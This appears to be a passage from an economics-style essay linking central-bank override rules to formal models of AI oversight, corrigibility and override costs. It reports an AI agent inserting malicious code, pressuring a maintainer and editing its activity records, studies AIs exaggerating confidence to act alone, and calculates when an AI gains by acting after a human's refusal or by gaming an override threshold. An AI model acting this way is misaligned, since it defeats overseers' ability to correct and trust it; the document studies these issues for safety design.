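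The useful evidence on whether a central bank is accommodating shocks or surrendering to political pressure comes from years without large shocks. A bank that accommodates shocks should concede more after larger ones, and its concessions should sometimes tighten policy. If it is surrendering to pressure, its concessions should nearly always favour lower rates and follow the electoral calendar. Long-term inflation expectations should also rise, because people learn that the bank gives way even when there is no shock.

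By these tests, Nixon's pressure on Burns looks like surrender. It came before an election and two years before the 1973 oil shock, and Drechsel's estimates show higher inflation expectations without higher output. Most of the Turkish record looks the same, since the bank cut rates in late 2021 with inflation already near 20 percent. The cuts of early 2020 are ambiguous, because central banks almost everywhere cut rates when the pandemic began. The dismissal of Uysal came closer to proper use of an override, because the currency was collapsing and the president allowed much tighter policy, though only for four months.

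The Federal Reserve did not obviously give in to pressure in 2026. Trump wanted lower rates, but the Fed raised them in September under Kevin Warsh, the chairman he had appointed in May. On 28 October it left them unchanged by ten votes to two. Governor Lisa Cook was one of the two who wanted another increase, according to the German investor article *Fed-Gouverneurin Lisa Cook* (2026). She had always voted with the majority before, as The Straits Times notes, so the threat of dismissal had not made her more compliant.

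One governor's vote is weak evidence about the other eleven members. The October decision came six days before the congressional elections, and a merely cautious committee would have acted the same way as one that wanted to avoid a fight. Cook's position may also have made her bolder, since voting for lower rates would have looked like an attempt to save her job.

### Whether a public override protects the delegate

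The dispute over Australia's section 11 did not settle whether a public override makes covert pressure harder to excuse or gives ministers a threat to use. In the example, an override can help or harm, depending on its cost and the cost of a covert route, such as dismissing the delegate on a pretext. The table gives the expected loss with b = 2, assuming both routes produce the same policy for that year.

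| Cost of the covert route | No formal override | Formal override costing 0.24 | Formal override costing 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.18 | 3.18 | 3.18 |
| 0.24 | 2.99 | 2.99 | 3.18 |
| 2 | 3.17 | 2.99 | 3.18 |
| 7 or more | 3.36 | 2.99 | 3.18 |

A formal override at the right cost never does harm here, and it helps most where governors are otherwise almost impossible to remove. It invites harmful pressure only if that cost is too low. It does nothing for a delegate whom the principal can already dismiss at a cost of 0.1, unless having a formal override makes a covert attack more shameful, an effect nobody has measured.

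Canada offers some evidence that such an effect exists. Its government attacked Coyne when it had no power to direct him. Since Parliament created that power in 1967, no government has tried to remove a governor mid-term. But a government there can still replace a governor more quietly by not reappointing him. John Crow, a governor known for his strictness on inflation, left when his term ended in early 1994, after he and a newly elected government failed to agree on the terms for a second one. A long term without the possibility of reappointment would remove this option, which a public override does not, and would also leave the governor with less to lose by refusing a private request.

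In the United States, a dispute about interest rates became a dispute about Lisa Cook's mortgage forms because the president cannot legally overrule the Federal Reserve on rates but may be able to remove a governor over such forms. With an override like Canada's, he would have had to state the rate he wanted and take responsibility for the result. That would probably have been better for Cook and for public understanding of the dispute. It might not have satisfied a president who wanted lasting control, because a directive expires, while whoever holds Cook's seat can vote on rates until 2038.

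Publicity alone would probably not have protected the Turkish governors, because Erdoğan was already open about what he wanted and why he had dismissed them. An override power helps only if dismissing the governor is harder for a government than using the override. A legislature that adds an override should therefore also protect the governor's tenure.

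## How formal models of AI oversight treat an override

An AI system that works for people is also a delegate, and people can usually stop it or change its instructions. Monetary economists want to restrain the principal, but AI researchers have mostly worried that a capable system could prevent an override, so they ask what would lead it to accept one. Their models describe the delegate's reasons for giving way in detail, but contain much less detail about the principal's reasons for interfering.

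### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, modelled a single decision. An AI is considering an act that is worth U to the human. The human knows U. The AI wants whatever the human wants but has only a rough idea of what U is. It moves first and has three options:

1. It can act at once, which yields U.
2. It can switch itself off, which yields 0.
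3. It can propose the act and wait. The human then either allows the act, which yields U, or switches the AI off, which yields 0.

A human who judges correctly allows the act when U is positive and stops it when U is negative, so waiting yields U or 0, whichever is larger. Acting at once yields the same gains but also incurs every loss, and switching off gives up every gain. Waiting is therefore never worse than the other two options, and it is strictly better if the AI thinks U could be positive or negative.

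For example, suppose U is +10 with probability 0.8 and -20 with probability 0.2. Acting at once is worth 4 on average, switching off is worth 0, and waiting is worth 8. Waiting is worth 4 more than acting because the human prevents a loss of 20 one time in five, so the AI waits even though it thinks the act is probably good.

The AI defers because the human's choice carries information about U. If a coin toss decided whether to stop the AI, waiting would be worth only 2, and the AI would do better to act. An AI already certain of U would gain nothing by waiting. In Lohmann's model, by contrast, the delegate already knows what the principal wants and accommodates only because the principal would otherwise overrule it.

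### When the human makes mistakes

Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, calculate the value to an AI of waiting for the decision of a human who sometimes errs. They model her as a rational player who occasionally pursues the opposite of her real aims. Waiting is better than acting at once if the harm she prevents is greater, on average, than the benefit she blocks.

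If the human in the example errs with probability e, whether the act is good or bad, waiting is worth 8 - 12e. Acting at once is worth 4, so waiting is better as long as e is below one third. If the AI instead thinks there is only a 2 percent chance of harm, acting at once is worth 9.4, and waiting is better only if the human errs less than about 4 percent of the time. The more confident the AI is that its act is good, the more reliable the human must be for deference to be the better choice.

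Waiting for the human's decision can be worse than acting without her only if she stops good acts, because the value the AI would have produced is then lost. An overseer who is too strict can therefore be worse than no overseer. Allowing bad acts makes an overseer less useful, but the result is the same as if the AI had acted without her.

The formula from Wängberg and colleagues needs only the average error rates for good and bad acts, so it treats mistakes as equally likely whether the stakes are large or small. The human in the original game errs mostly when little is at stake, which does less damage. For an AI whose belief about U follows a normal distribution with mean m and variance s^2, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that the advantage of waiting over the next best option is

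s^2 R - |m| Q

where R is the average rate at which the human's probability of allowing the act rises with its true value, and Q is the probability that she reverses what the AI would have done by itself. The second term is what the AI would expect to lose if reversals came at random. The first is what it gains because they do not. They illustrate a case where the first term is too small with a self-driving car that is taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car has a good idea of what it should do and the toddler has very little, so the car should not offer the toddler an off switch.

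A designer could try to make the AI defer more by making it less confident than the evidence justifies. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculated that this reduces the value the AI produces, especially when it has many actions to choose from.

### A human with present bias

The models above treat human error as a kind of noise. Present bias is more systematic. Suppose an act costs 1 now and yields 2 later, and that the human has a beta of 0.4. At the moment of choice, she values the act at

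-1 + 0.4 x 2 = -0.2

and stops it, although its undiscounted value is +1. A patient AI system, one that gives later consequences more weight than its principal does at the moment of choice, would get 1 by acting and gets 0 by waiting. Deference therefore loses 1.

The same bias can also lead the human to allow a bad act when its benefit comes first. An act that gains 1 now and loses 2 later has an undiscounted value of -1, but the human values it at 1 - 0.8 = +0.2 and allows it. If the AI knows this, it should switch itself off instead of asking. The human's mistakes are therefore predictable from timing, since she blocks good acts whose losses come first and allows bad acts whose gains come first.

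Asking the human several times would average out random errors, but a present-biased human gives the same answer every time unless the timing changes. If she were asked one period earlier, she would value the investment at 0.4 x (2 - 1) = +0.4 and approve it.

What the AI should do is less clear when it does not know how large the later benefit is. Suppose the act still costs 1 now, but the benefit is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 5. The human, who knows the benefit, should stop the act if the benefit is below 1, but with a beta of 0.4 she stops it whenever the benefit is below 2.5.

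| Arrangement | Average value |
|---|---|
| The AI acts without waiting | 1.50 |
| The AI waits for an unbiased human | 1.60 |
| The AI waits for a human with beta = 0.4 | 1.375 |

Waiting is better than acting in this case only if beta is above 0.5. At 0.4, the acts that the human stops are worth +0.25 on average, so the AI can no longer infer from a stop that the act was a bad idea. An AI that aims at undiscounted value would still do better on average by going ahead after the human had said no.

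A small chance of disaster reverses this conclusion. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that the act will do 100 units of harm later instead of any good. The human values that outcome at -41, so she stops the act despite her bias. Acting without waiting is now worth 0.48 on average, while waiting for the biased human is worth 1.36. As with central banks, the extreme cases justify having an override.

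All of this assumes that the undiscounted value is the right one. Economists usually justify this assumption on the grounds that the human would have chosen that way in advance. But a human may stop an act for reasons other than impatience, and an AI that attributed every stop to present bias would have an excuse to ignore them all.

### When the AI knows something the human does not

The off-switch game also assumes that the human knows everything relevant. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues dropped this assumption and found that an AI may do best to act without asking, even if the human is perfectly rational and shares its aims.

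In their example, an AI writes code to delete some files. The computer runs either version 1.0 or version 2.0 of an operating system, and only the human knows which. The code is either old-style or modern, and only the AI knows which. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

| | Old-style code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | -5 |
| Version 2.0 | -1 | +5 |

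If the AI always asks, the human learns nothing from the question. She refuses on version 1.0, where the average payoff is -1, and agrees on version 2.0, where it is +2, so the expected payoff is 1. The human and the AI do better if the AI runs old-style code without asking and asks only about modern code. She gives the same answers as before, but they collect the +3 that she would have blocked. Though they occasionally get -1, the expected payoff rises to 1.75.

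Garber and colleagues prove that the AI can always defer without loss if it has no useful information that the human lacks, and never needs to defer if the human has no useful information that it lacks. Otherwise, more information has no consistent effect on how often the AI defers. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, giving the human the full version number instead of just the first digit makes the AI defer less often, because the two can then divide the decisions more efficiently. If the AI can tell the human everything it has observed, always deferring is again an optimal policy, but letting it share only part of what it has observed can reduce deference.

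These results concern policies that maximise the shared payoff, so in one sense they serve the human's interests. Garber and colleagues note, however, that the payoff she acts to maximise may not capture everything she wants. Present bias, for example, can make the two differ. Garber and colleagues also assume that asking the human does not lower the payoff. Human attention is scarce in practice, and later models include a penalty for using it.

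### The Oversight Game

Overman and Bayati (2025), in *The Oversight Game*, extended the off-switch game to a series of decisions. At each step, a finished AI system proposes an action, then chooses either to play, which means carrying it out without permission, or to ask. At the same time, without knowing the AI's choice, the human chooses either to trust the AI or to oversee it. She can replace the action or shut the system down only if the AI asks and she oversees. Otherwise, the proposed action goes ahead.

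In the main version of the game, both players receive the same reward, which includes a large penalty for any unsafe action and small penalties each time the AI asks and each time the human oversees. Both players therefore do best when they avoid accidents with as little supervision as possible.

The main result is that if an AI gains by acting alone in a situation where it used to ask, the human does not lose. This requires the interaction to be a potential game, meaning that a single function measures what either player gains by changing its own behaviour. It also requires that the human gets no benefit outside that function from being the one who decides. Identical rewards satisfy both conditions, but the guarantee is then nearly a tautology, because anything good for the AI is good for the human by definition.

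A second result applies when the players have identical rewards. If they can avoid unsafe actions altogether, some pair of policies does so with the least oversight that safety allows. This helps only if someone specifies in advance which actions are unsafe, and lawmakers face the same difficulty when they try to define an emergency.

The guarantee weakens if the players value outcomes differently. If their valuations never differ by more than d, the AI must gain more than 2d from its autonomy for Overman and Bayati's result to guarantee that the human benefits too. In the present-bias example, the AI values the act at +1 and the human values it at -0.2, a difference of 1.2. The AI would have to gain more than 2.4 but gains only 1, so the guarantee does not apply, and the human loses by her own valuation at that moment.

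Overman and Bayati tested the game in two settings. In the simpler one, an AI learned an efficient route across a grid, and then they added lava. The human could recognise danger but knew nothing about the goal, and corrected the AI by picking a safe move at random. After training, the pair avoided the lava completely and still reached the goal, with the AI asking and the human overseeing at about 28 percent of steps. In the other setting, language models carried out office and household tasks with ambiguous instructions, such as giving guests access to a smart lock. The AI learned to ask in 99.4 percent of risky situations and only 3.9 percent of safe ones. But a second language model played the human, and it trained on the same reward as the AI. The experiment therefore shows that two cooperative programs can learn to coordinate, but not how a tired or impatient person would behave.

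The largest difference from Lohmann's model, in which the principal can overrule any decision, is that the human cannot overrule an AI that chooses to play (act without asking). Overman and Bayati deliberately left out such overrides to represent situations where forced intervention is too costly or not feasible. The override cost is effectively infinite when the AI acts alone, so safety depends entirely on the AI's willingness to ask. When it does ask, the human's only cost is the effort of overseeing.

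### When asking does not get the human's attention

Tong (2026) found in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* that this willingness may not be enough when each player has private information. The human knows what she values, and the AI knows whether its proposed action is sound. The players still choose at the same time and share a reward. Asking has a cost, but overseeing now has one only if the AI has asked.

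Tong's example is a warehouse robot about to take an item from a high shelf. Its sensors show that a bracket is giving way, which the human supervisor cannot see. Taking the item is worth -840 if the bracket is faulty and +430 if it is sound, and the supervisor thinks there is a 30 percent chance of a fault. She therefore expects an average gain of 49 and would let the robot proceed if it asked. Asking would lower the payoff by 100, and the robot predicts that it would not change her decision, so it takes the item without asking and the stack falls.

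If the supervisor understood that the robot asks only when something is wrong, she would stop it every time it asked, whatever her own estimate of the danger. The robot is not sure that she minds the harm enough to stop the action, but asking is worthwhile if the chance that she does is above 100/840, or about 12 percent. In the example, the chance is 50 percent, and a shared understanding of what a question means is worth an average of 96 per decision.

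Without that understanding, avoidable harm occurs whenever the supervisor's estimate of the danger is below about 34 percent and the chance that she minds is above 12 percent. Tong derives these limits for a single decision with two types of human and two types of action, where the human can only accept the action or stop it. Tong calls the supervisor who misses the signal "myopic", but the supervisor's error is ignoring what a question reveals, not undervaluing the future.

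When the same situation recurs, the supervisor may learn from accidents. The robot can also ask every time there is danger, so that she learns from the first question and responds from the next round on. The first question has an immediate downside and helps only later, so whether it is worthwhile depends on how much the players value later rounds. Asking is better than never asking if the chance that she minds is above 12 percent divided by the discount factor, which is the weight both players give the next round relative to the current one. If that weight is one half, the threshold is 24 percent.

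### Effort, price and loss

The human's cost in the Oversight Game and Tong's extension differs from Lohmann's c, though the two are easy to confuse. It is the effort of examining a proposal, which she makes whether or not she then changes anything. Because she has already made that effort when she decides whether to override, it cannot deter her from overriding. It only makes her examine proposals less often.

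Present bias makes this worse, because the effort comes now and the benefit comes later. If paying attention takes an effort of 1 and prevents an expected harm of 2, a human with a beta of 0.4 values the benefit at only 0.8 and doesn't pay attention. A person who stops worthwhile acts when she is paying attention may therefore also pay attention too rarely.

An override cost in Lohmann's sense falls on the human only if she overrides, which makes it a commitment device. When she stops an act that costs 1 now and yields 2 later, she gains 0.2 by her valuation at that moment, so an immediate override cost of 0.25 would be enough to make her allow it. She would still stop an act that costs 1 now and yields nothing later, because stopping it saves her 1. A delayed override cost would have to exceed 0.5 to have the same effect, since she would count only 40 percent of it. Neither the off-switch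 game nor the Oversight Game includes such a cost. In both, once the human can decide, stopping the AI carries no extra cost for her compared with letting it continue.

An override can also cause a loss as measured by the AI's own objective. In the same example, a patient AI values the act at +1, so a stop loses it 1. This loss doesn't restrain the human, but it can give the AI a reason to resist the override. Lohmann's delegate can avoid an override only by accommodation. An actual AI system might have other ways, and a designer who treated its loss as a substitute for an override cost would strengthen the AI's incentive to resist instead of the human's incentive not to override.

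### Removing the AI's reason to resist

Researchers who study corrigibility try to remove that reason. Corrigibility is an AI system's disposition to accept correction or shutdown by its legitimate overseers without resisting. Soares and colleagues set out the usual criteria in 2015, and Nayebi restates them in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025). A corrigible system shuts down when its overseers ask, and it has no incentive to prevent them from asking or to cause its own shutdown. Any systems it creates are also corrigible. Otherwise, the system pursues its normal goal.

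The off-switch game meets some of these criteria through uncertainty, but only if the AI's model of what humans value is broadly right. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows that an AI with an error in this model can disregard a shutdown instruction it ought to follow, and mentions a faulty discount rate as one such error. In the present-bias example, an AI that overlooked the 1 percent chance of disaster would calculate that it should not wait. This weakness is serious because people want an off switch mainly for cases in which the designers have made a mistake. Carey therefore favours systems whose obedience depends on one small, verified component instead of a complete and correct model of human values.

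Nayebi proposes a design in which deference does not depend on the AI's estimate of what the human wants. The AI has five separate goals in strict order of priority: deferring to the human, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and, last, doing its task well. The goals are weighted so that success at the task can never make up for a failure to defer. In a one-step version of the game from Garber and colleagues, this AI always waits, however often the human errs and whoever has the better information. A real system would have to learn these goals from data, so the guarantee depends on how accurately it learns them.

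Such an AI's design protects against its own mistaken confidence but not against the human's mistakes. Nayebi proves that corrigibility and benefit to the human are logically independent. The design guarantees a non-negative expected benefit only if shutdown is not harmful on average and the human stops every act she should expect to be worse than shutdown.

A present-biased human does not meet that last condition. She approves the act that yields 1 now and loses 2 later, and a perfectly corrigible AI carries it out, for a net loss of 1. An override cost would not help with this mistake, since she does not want to override. It helps with the opposite mistake, where she stops a worthwhile act because its losses come before its gains, and it gives the AI no reason to resist her.

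## Setting an override cost for a patient AI system

Suppose a city lets an AI system decide when to repair its water pipes. The system replaces pipes before they burst, while the council would often rather spend the money on something residents will notice sooner. Because the system is more patient than the council, the council has much the same reason to make overrides costly as a government with an independent central bank. No published proposal appears to calibrate such a cost for an AI system. The design below is an inference from the models of monetary policy and present bias. It uses invented numbers, and nobody has tested it.

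*Adversarial Elicitation* (2026) comes closest. It models a principal who can commit to a decision rule, such as an algorithm, and who chooses the probability that the commitment will bind her. Full commitment corresponds to a fully automated system, but the party with the information can respond to it by telling her nothing useful, which is a reason to stop short of full automation. An override cost works differently from this probability, because a principal can choose to incur a high cost in a disaster, whereas a fixed probability of being bound is the same in a disaster as in an ordinary year.

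Experiments tend to compare the extremes. In *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025), some participants could override a pricing algorithm at any time, while others who chose the algorithm had to accept its prices until the next period, which amounts to a free override with a delay.

### Who enforces the cost

The cost should come from human institutions. The AI itself should never resist an override, delay it or penalise the council for it.

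This fits what the main developers currently publish. Anthropic wants its Claude models, above all, not to undermine "appropriate human mechanisms to oversee AI" during the current phase of development. A waiting period that the council adopts and the city's auditor enforces could be one of those mechanisms. An AI that imposed its own waiting period because it thought the council impatient would undermine such mechanisms. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, benefiting humanity is the company's goal, not one its models should pursue autonomously. The models should follow a chain of command that includes instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. An AI that held out against the council for the sake of future residents would break that chain of command, even if it was right about the pipes.

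Keeping the AI out of enforcement also makes its faults easier to recognise, because any delay it causes is then a fault. A commenter on *Claude's new constitution*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that developers who give a system complicated goals can no longer treat its failure to cooperate as a clear warning. Permitting an AI to delay some overrides would create the same problem, because nobody could be sure whether a delay was part of its job or the beginning of resistance.

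An AI could also influence overrides without obstructing any. *Structural Approach to Guiding a Present-Biased Agent* (2026) models a person with present bias who works through a network of tasks. Someone who wants the person to complete certain tasks can remove distracting ones or add shortcuts. An AI could steer the council in the same way by choosing which options it saw and in what order. The council would still feel free, so the designers of the override procedure should also control how options reach it.

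The council cannot enforce the cost itself, because it could waive the charge whenever it was tempted. *The Enlightened Absolutists*, an essay that argues for structures that make defection costly, describes how lenders distrusted the English Crown until major changes to loan terms required Parliament's assent. The auditor would have a similar role, controlling the charge while the council kept the decision to override. This would meet the condition in Rost's *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) that the authority to override rest with identifiable human institutions and not require abilities they lack.

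### A waiting period

Skipping this year's repairs brings the council a gain of 1 now and a loss of 1.5 later, when pipes burst. With a beta of 0.5, the council values an immediate override at

1 - 0.5 x 1.5 = +0.25

and goes ahead. If the override takes effect one period after the council asks for it, both the gain and the loss lie in the future, and the council values it at

0.5 x (1 - 1.5) = -0.25

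so it doesn't ask.

The delay works whatever the value of beta. An override that gains g now and loses l later is worth g - beta x l to the council if it is immediate, but beta x (g - l) if it is delayed, which is positive only when the gain exceeds the loss. The delay only has to be longer than what the council experiences as the present, whereas a charge has to match the strength of the bias. A charge of 0.3 is enough when beta is 0.5, but if beta fell to 0.3, the immediate override would be worth 0.55 and the charge would be too low. The delay also helps against the temptation that expectations create, since an override that people see coming can't surprise them.

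In an emergency, however, a delay does great harm. If a fire cuts off the hospital's water and sending the repair crews there today is worth 20, permission to send them next month is worthless. Danielsson and Uthemann (2025) raise a harder version of this problem in finance, arguing that people cannot effectively oversee an AI operating at machine speed and that involving people in crisis interventions may make crises more likely and more severe. A formal waiting period would slow human decisions further.

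The council therefore needs both a free override that takes effect after a delay and an immediate one that carries a charge. With the charge set at 0.3, the council uses neither override when tempted, but in the fire it accepts the charge and sends the crews.

The paid route also gives the council less reason to request overrides as insurance. If only delayed overrides existed, the council could file a request every month in case an emergency had arisen by the time it took effect. In a month without an emergency, it would then use the override to skip repairs, for a true loss of 0.5. Even a council that foresaw this would file whenever the chance of an emergency exceeded about 2.4 percent, because the insurance is worth 20 in an emergency. If the council can get an immediate override at a cost of 0.3, the insurance saves it only 0.3 in an emergency, so filing is worthwhile only if the chance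 of an emergency is above about 60 percent. A council that did not expect to skip repairs might still file every month, so each request should name the particular decision it would change.

Delay can also encourage overrides that the council would otherwise put off. Suppose the AI has neglected a reservoir, and overriding it would cost 1 now and save 1.5 later. The council values this at -0.25 today but at +0.25 if it takes effect next period, so it files the request. When the override is due to take effect, the council will want to withdraw the request, so withdrawals should have the same delay as requests.

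### Votes, reasons and deposits

A supermajority rule makes an override harder to obtain without attaching a penalty to it. Suppose each of a council's nine members, judging independently, would vote to override with probability 0.9 in an emergency, 0.5 when tempted and 0.7 when the AI has made an error that takes some expertise to see.

| Votes needed | Emergency overrides approved | Tempting overrides approved | Errors corrected |
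|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 9 | 99.9 percent | 50 percent | 90 percent |
| 7 of 9 | 95 percent | 9 percent | 46 percent |

The stricter rule stops most of the tempting overrides and few of the urgent ones, but it also blocks more than half of the corrections. It stops the tempting overrides only because the members are tempted independently. If an election is approaching and all nine want the same popular project, requiring seven votes won't stop them.

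Requiring published reasons, the main deterrent in the Australian and Canadian central bank laws, doesn't slow an override if the reasons are published afterwards. Over time, the published reasons would also provide a record of how often the AI had been wrong, which no other instrument does. They deter overrides only if there is an audience that can judge them. A person using an AI system at home has no audience. Few residents know much about pipe corrosion, and many might trust whichever side sounded more expert. Publication can also be dangerous if the reason for the override is a security flaw that an attacker could use.

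A forfeited deposit better suits someone who asks an AI to manage their savings. They could agree to lose 100 dollars each time they overrule it. For a city, the money would come from taxpayers, so losing it would hardly restrain the councillors. Obstfeld's salary cut was meant to solve this problem. The company that supplies the AI should not receive the deposit, because it would then earn money from bad decisions that provoked overrides.

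| Instrument | Temptation | Emergency | AI error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | Stops it without knowledge of beta | Too slow | Free to correct, but the error continues meanwhile |
| Supermajority | Stops it if members are tempted independently | Usually passes, once members can meet | Often blocks the correction of obscure errors |
| Published reasons | Depends on an attentive audience | Immediate | Creates a record of past errors |
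| Forfeited deposit | Stops it if the deposit is large enough and the decision-maker loses it | Immediate | Blocks small corrections |

### Three reasons to override and one price

An AI system differs most from Lohmann's central banker in the last column, because it will make mistakes that the principal has to correct and the banker never does. The principal may gain less from correcting such a mistake than from giving in to a temptation.

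Suppose that, at the moment of choice, the council values giving in to temptation at 3, dealing with an emergency at 20, and correcting an AI error at 2. The council overrides the AI whenever the value of doing so exceeds the override cost.

| Cost of an immediate override | Temptation (3) | Emergency (20) | AI error (2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Overrides | Overrides | Overrides |
| 2.5 | Overrides | Overrides | Leaves the error |
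| 4 | Leaves the AI alone | Overrides | Leaves the error |
| 25 | Leaves the AI alone | Leaves the AI alone | Leaves the error |
| 1 for a verified error, 8 otherwise | Leaves the AI alone | Overrides | Overrides |

Lohmann's rule would put the cost just above the ordinary temptation, at a little over 3. No flat cost can stop the temptation and still allow the correction. A cost between 2 and 3 is the worst choice, because it stops only the correction.

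The last row gets all three right by using two override costs. The council overrides at once, and a verifier later rules on whether the AI had made an error. The override costs the council 1 if the verifier confirms an error and 8 otherwise.

A tempted council might falsely claim an error. If the verifier passes a share f of false claims, the council expects to pay

8 - 7f

which exceeds 3, and so deters it, as long as f is below 5/7. If the verifier rejects a share r of true claims, a council with a real error to correct expects to pay

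1 + 7r

which is less than 2 only if r is below 1/7. The verifier can therefore be rather poor at catching false claims but has to be good at recognising true ones. It must confirm more than 86 percent of real errors and fewer than 71 percent of invented ones.

Setting the charge for verified errors to zero would relax the verifier's harder requirement, allowing it to reject up to a quarter of true claims. The maximum share of false claims it could accept would fall only from 5 in 7 to 5 in 8. That seems a good trade when errors are hard to prove, although a small charge might still discourage frivolous claims.

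These limits assume that the override happens before the verifier rules. If the council could wait for the ruling and drop its claim after a rejection, it would always try a false claim, because the claim would yield a net gain of 2 if the verifier accepted it and nothing otherwise.

The timing of the charge also matters, because the council has present bias. If it deposits 8 at once and gets 7 back after a successful claim, it counts the refund as only 3.5, so correcting an error appears to cost 4.5 and the council leaves the error alone. If it pays only after the ruling, it counts the charge of 1 for a successful claim as 0.5 and the charge of 8 for a failed claim as 4. The charge then works as long as the verifier rejects no more than 3 in 7 true claims and passes fewer than 2 in 7 false ones. Someone would have to guarantee that the council eventually paid.

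### Verifying an error

Costly verification gave good results for central banks because a verifier could look at the same economy as everyone else. An AI's error may be much harder to see. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, point out that oversight requires being able to detect failures, and that further review can correct a reviewer's slips but not a lack of understanding. Their example is language models changing complex software, where even the software's developers often don't understand what a change will do. A verifier in that position would reject many true claims for lack of proof, which is the mistake the two-price scheme tolerates least.

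The AI's own account of what it did is poor evidence. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) argues that an AI's output can appear competent without being accurate, so the human has to check it. An AI may also have an incentive to look better than it is. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (Lovén, Do and colleagues, 2026) studies an AI that reports its confidence and may act alone if the reported figure is high enough. The AI is rewarded in training both for accurate reports and for tasks it gets permission to carry out. The paper proves that such an AI will exaggerate its confidence whenever the reward for acting exceeds the penalty for the inaccuracy needed to get permission.

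For example, suppose an AI needs a reported confidence of 0.9 to act alone, and its penalty for a report r when its true confidence is p is (r - p)^2. If permission to act is worth only 0.04 on that scale, the AI reports at least 0.9 whenever its true confidence is above 0.7. Lovén and colleagues found the predicted exaggeration in an experiment with 540 configurations and again in two other model families. A separate critic that gains nothing from approval has no reason to exaggerate. Likewise, a verifier for the pipe system should use inspections and repair records that the system cannot alter, and no part of the system's reward should depend on the ruling.

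### Whether shutdown should be free

All of this assumes that the AI is basically sound but sometimes wrong. If nobody can verify its values, there is a good case against imposing any override cost.

The main reason is that evidence of serious trouble often begins as a suspicion. Suppose an engineer notices odd behaviour that might mean the system will eventually do 100 units of harm. With a charge of 8, stopping the system is worthwhile only if the chance of harm is above 8 percent, even ignoring the work lost. If most of the harm would fall on people outside the city, and the council counts only a tenth of the total, the chance must be above 80 percent. A verifier doesn't help much, because the council would still be charged whenever a reasonable suspicion turned out to be wrong. In the example, the emergency worth 20 easily justified the charge only because the council already knew it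 was an emergency.

Recent tests make such suspicions plausible. *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance* (Brunnermeier, 2026) describes an evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute in which AI agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. In the worst case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project, invented identities to put pressure on a maintainer and edited the records of its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The testers had disabled the developers' safeguards against cyberattacks, so the results don't show how often this would happen in normal use. But a verifier who relied on those edited records could have concluded there was no error.

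*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) adds that commitments involving AI systems can backfire by preventing recourse when the stakes are high. An override cost may also discourage people from delegating. In *Choose Your Agent* (2026), an experiment on negotiation, many users preferred an AI adviser they could overrule to an AI that acted for them, although the AI performed well. Most of these users said they wanted to keep full control. The instructions gave no information about how good the AI was, so some may just have been cautious.

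On the other hand, a council that can override the AI at no cost will skip the repairs every year, which makes the AI's patience useless. These losses are fairly certain, while the disaster may never happen. Overrides can also do harm. Rost cites the philosopher Giorgio Agamben's warning that emergency powers tend to become normal and expand, and a council has no reason to use a free override sparingly.

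Sensible delegation also doesn't always require proof that an AI's values are right. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) compares an AI's accuracy with how far its values differ from the principal's. It finds that a principal should hand over every kind of decision only to a nearly perfectly aligned AI, but that handing over particular kinds can be worthwhile even with significant misalignment, if the AI is accurate enough. A pipe-repair system that can only schedule crews and spend a fixed budget may meet this weaker standard, but a general system with access to the city's computers does not.

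However, their result concerns whether to delegate, and an override cost makes it harder to stop delegating once new evidence arrives. It may be worth giving an AI a trial without making it harder for the principal to overrule it later.

The two sides are easier to reconcile if the council separates stopping the AI from getting the money. Suppose the auditor controls the fund that holds the repair budget. The council can shut the AI down at any moment, without charge or explanation, and the city's engineers then schedule the repairs. The money stays in the fund, and spending it on something else still requires either the waiting period or the charge. Shutting the AI down therefore doesn't help a council that is tempted to spend the money elsewhere, but a council that is worried about the AI can still stop it and lose only its work.

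Under this arrangement, shutdown carries no override cost and the repairs remain protected. Most of that protection depends little on AI, since the same fund would restrain the council if engineers had made the decisions from the start. The override cost then applies only to a narrow set of choices about how to use the fund.

Some systems have no such neutral default. If a person uses an AI to block gambling websites, switching it off may unblock the sites. The designer can sometimes keep the block in a separate, simple program with its own waiting period. Where that is impossible, shutdown should still carry no override cost, at least while nobody can verify the AI's values, and the person has to accept a weaker commitment. Rost argues that the ability to shut down an AI in a governing role must be technically guaranteed and not merely written into law. An override cost of 8 would make such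 a guarantee much less valuable.

### An AI that knows the threshold

An AI that can predict the council could concede just enough to make an override not worth its cost, as Lohmann's delegate does. If an override costs 4 and the AI wants a different repair plan from the council's, it can offer one that the council would gain only 3.9 by overriding. The council accepts the plan, so no override occurs.

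This is roughly what the principal wants from a central banker with good aims, but when an AI's aims are uncertain, the override cost is also the amount of harm the AI can do without consequence. The two-price scheme gives the AI a further incentive to make its errors harder to prove. A council with a true claim faces an expected override cost of 1 + 7r, and harder-to-prove errors would raise r. If the verifier rejected every claim, the harm the AI could do without consequence would grow from 1 to 8.

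The number of decisions makes this worse. A central bank changes interest rates a few times a year, but an AI system may make thousands of choices a day. If each choice loses the council 0.01 and the override cost is 1, the council will never override any, even though a thousand such choices lose it 10. A single override should therefore let the council change a whole policy, such as how the system ranks districts, instead of just one repair.

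It is unclear whether current systems can predict a threshold well enough to exploit it. *The Confidence Game* (2026) asked AI agents how likely a user was to delegate a task after each of two possible reports. It counted an answer as right if both probabilities were within 0.10 of the user's true response. In one version the agents were right 66.7 percent of the time, but giving the best single answer in every case would have scored 73.0 percent. That difference could be due to chance, but the agents did no better than the constant guess.

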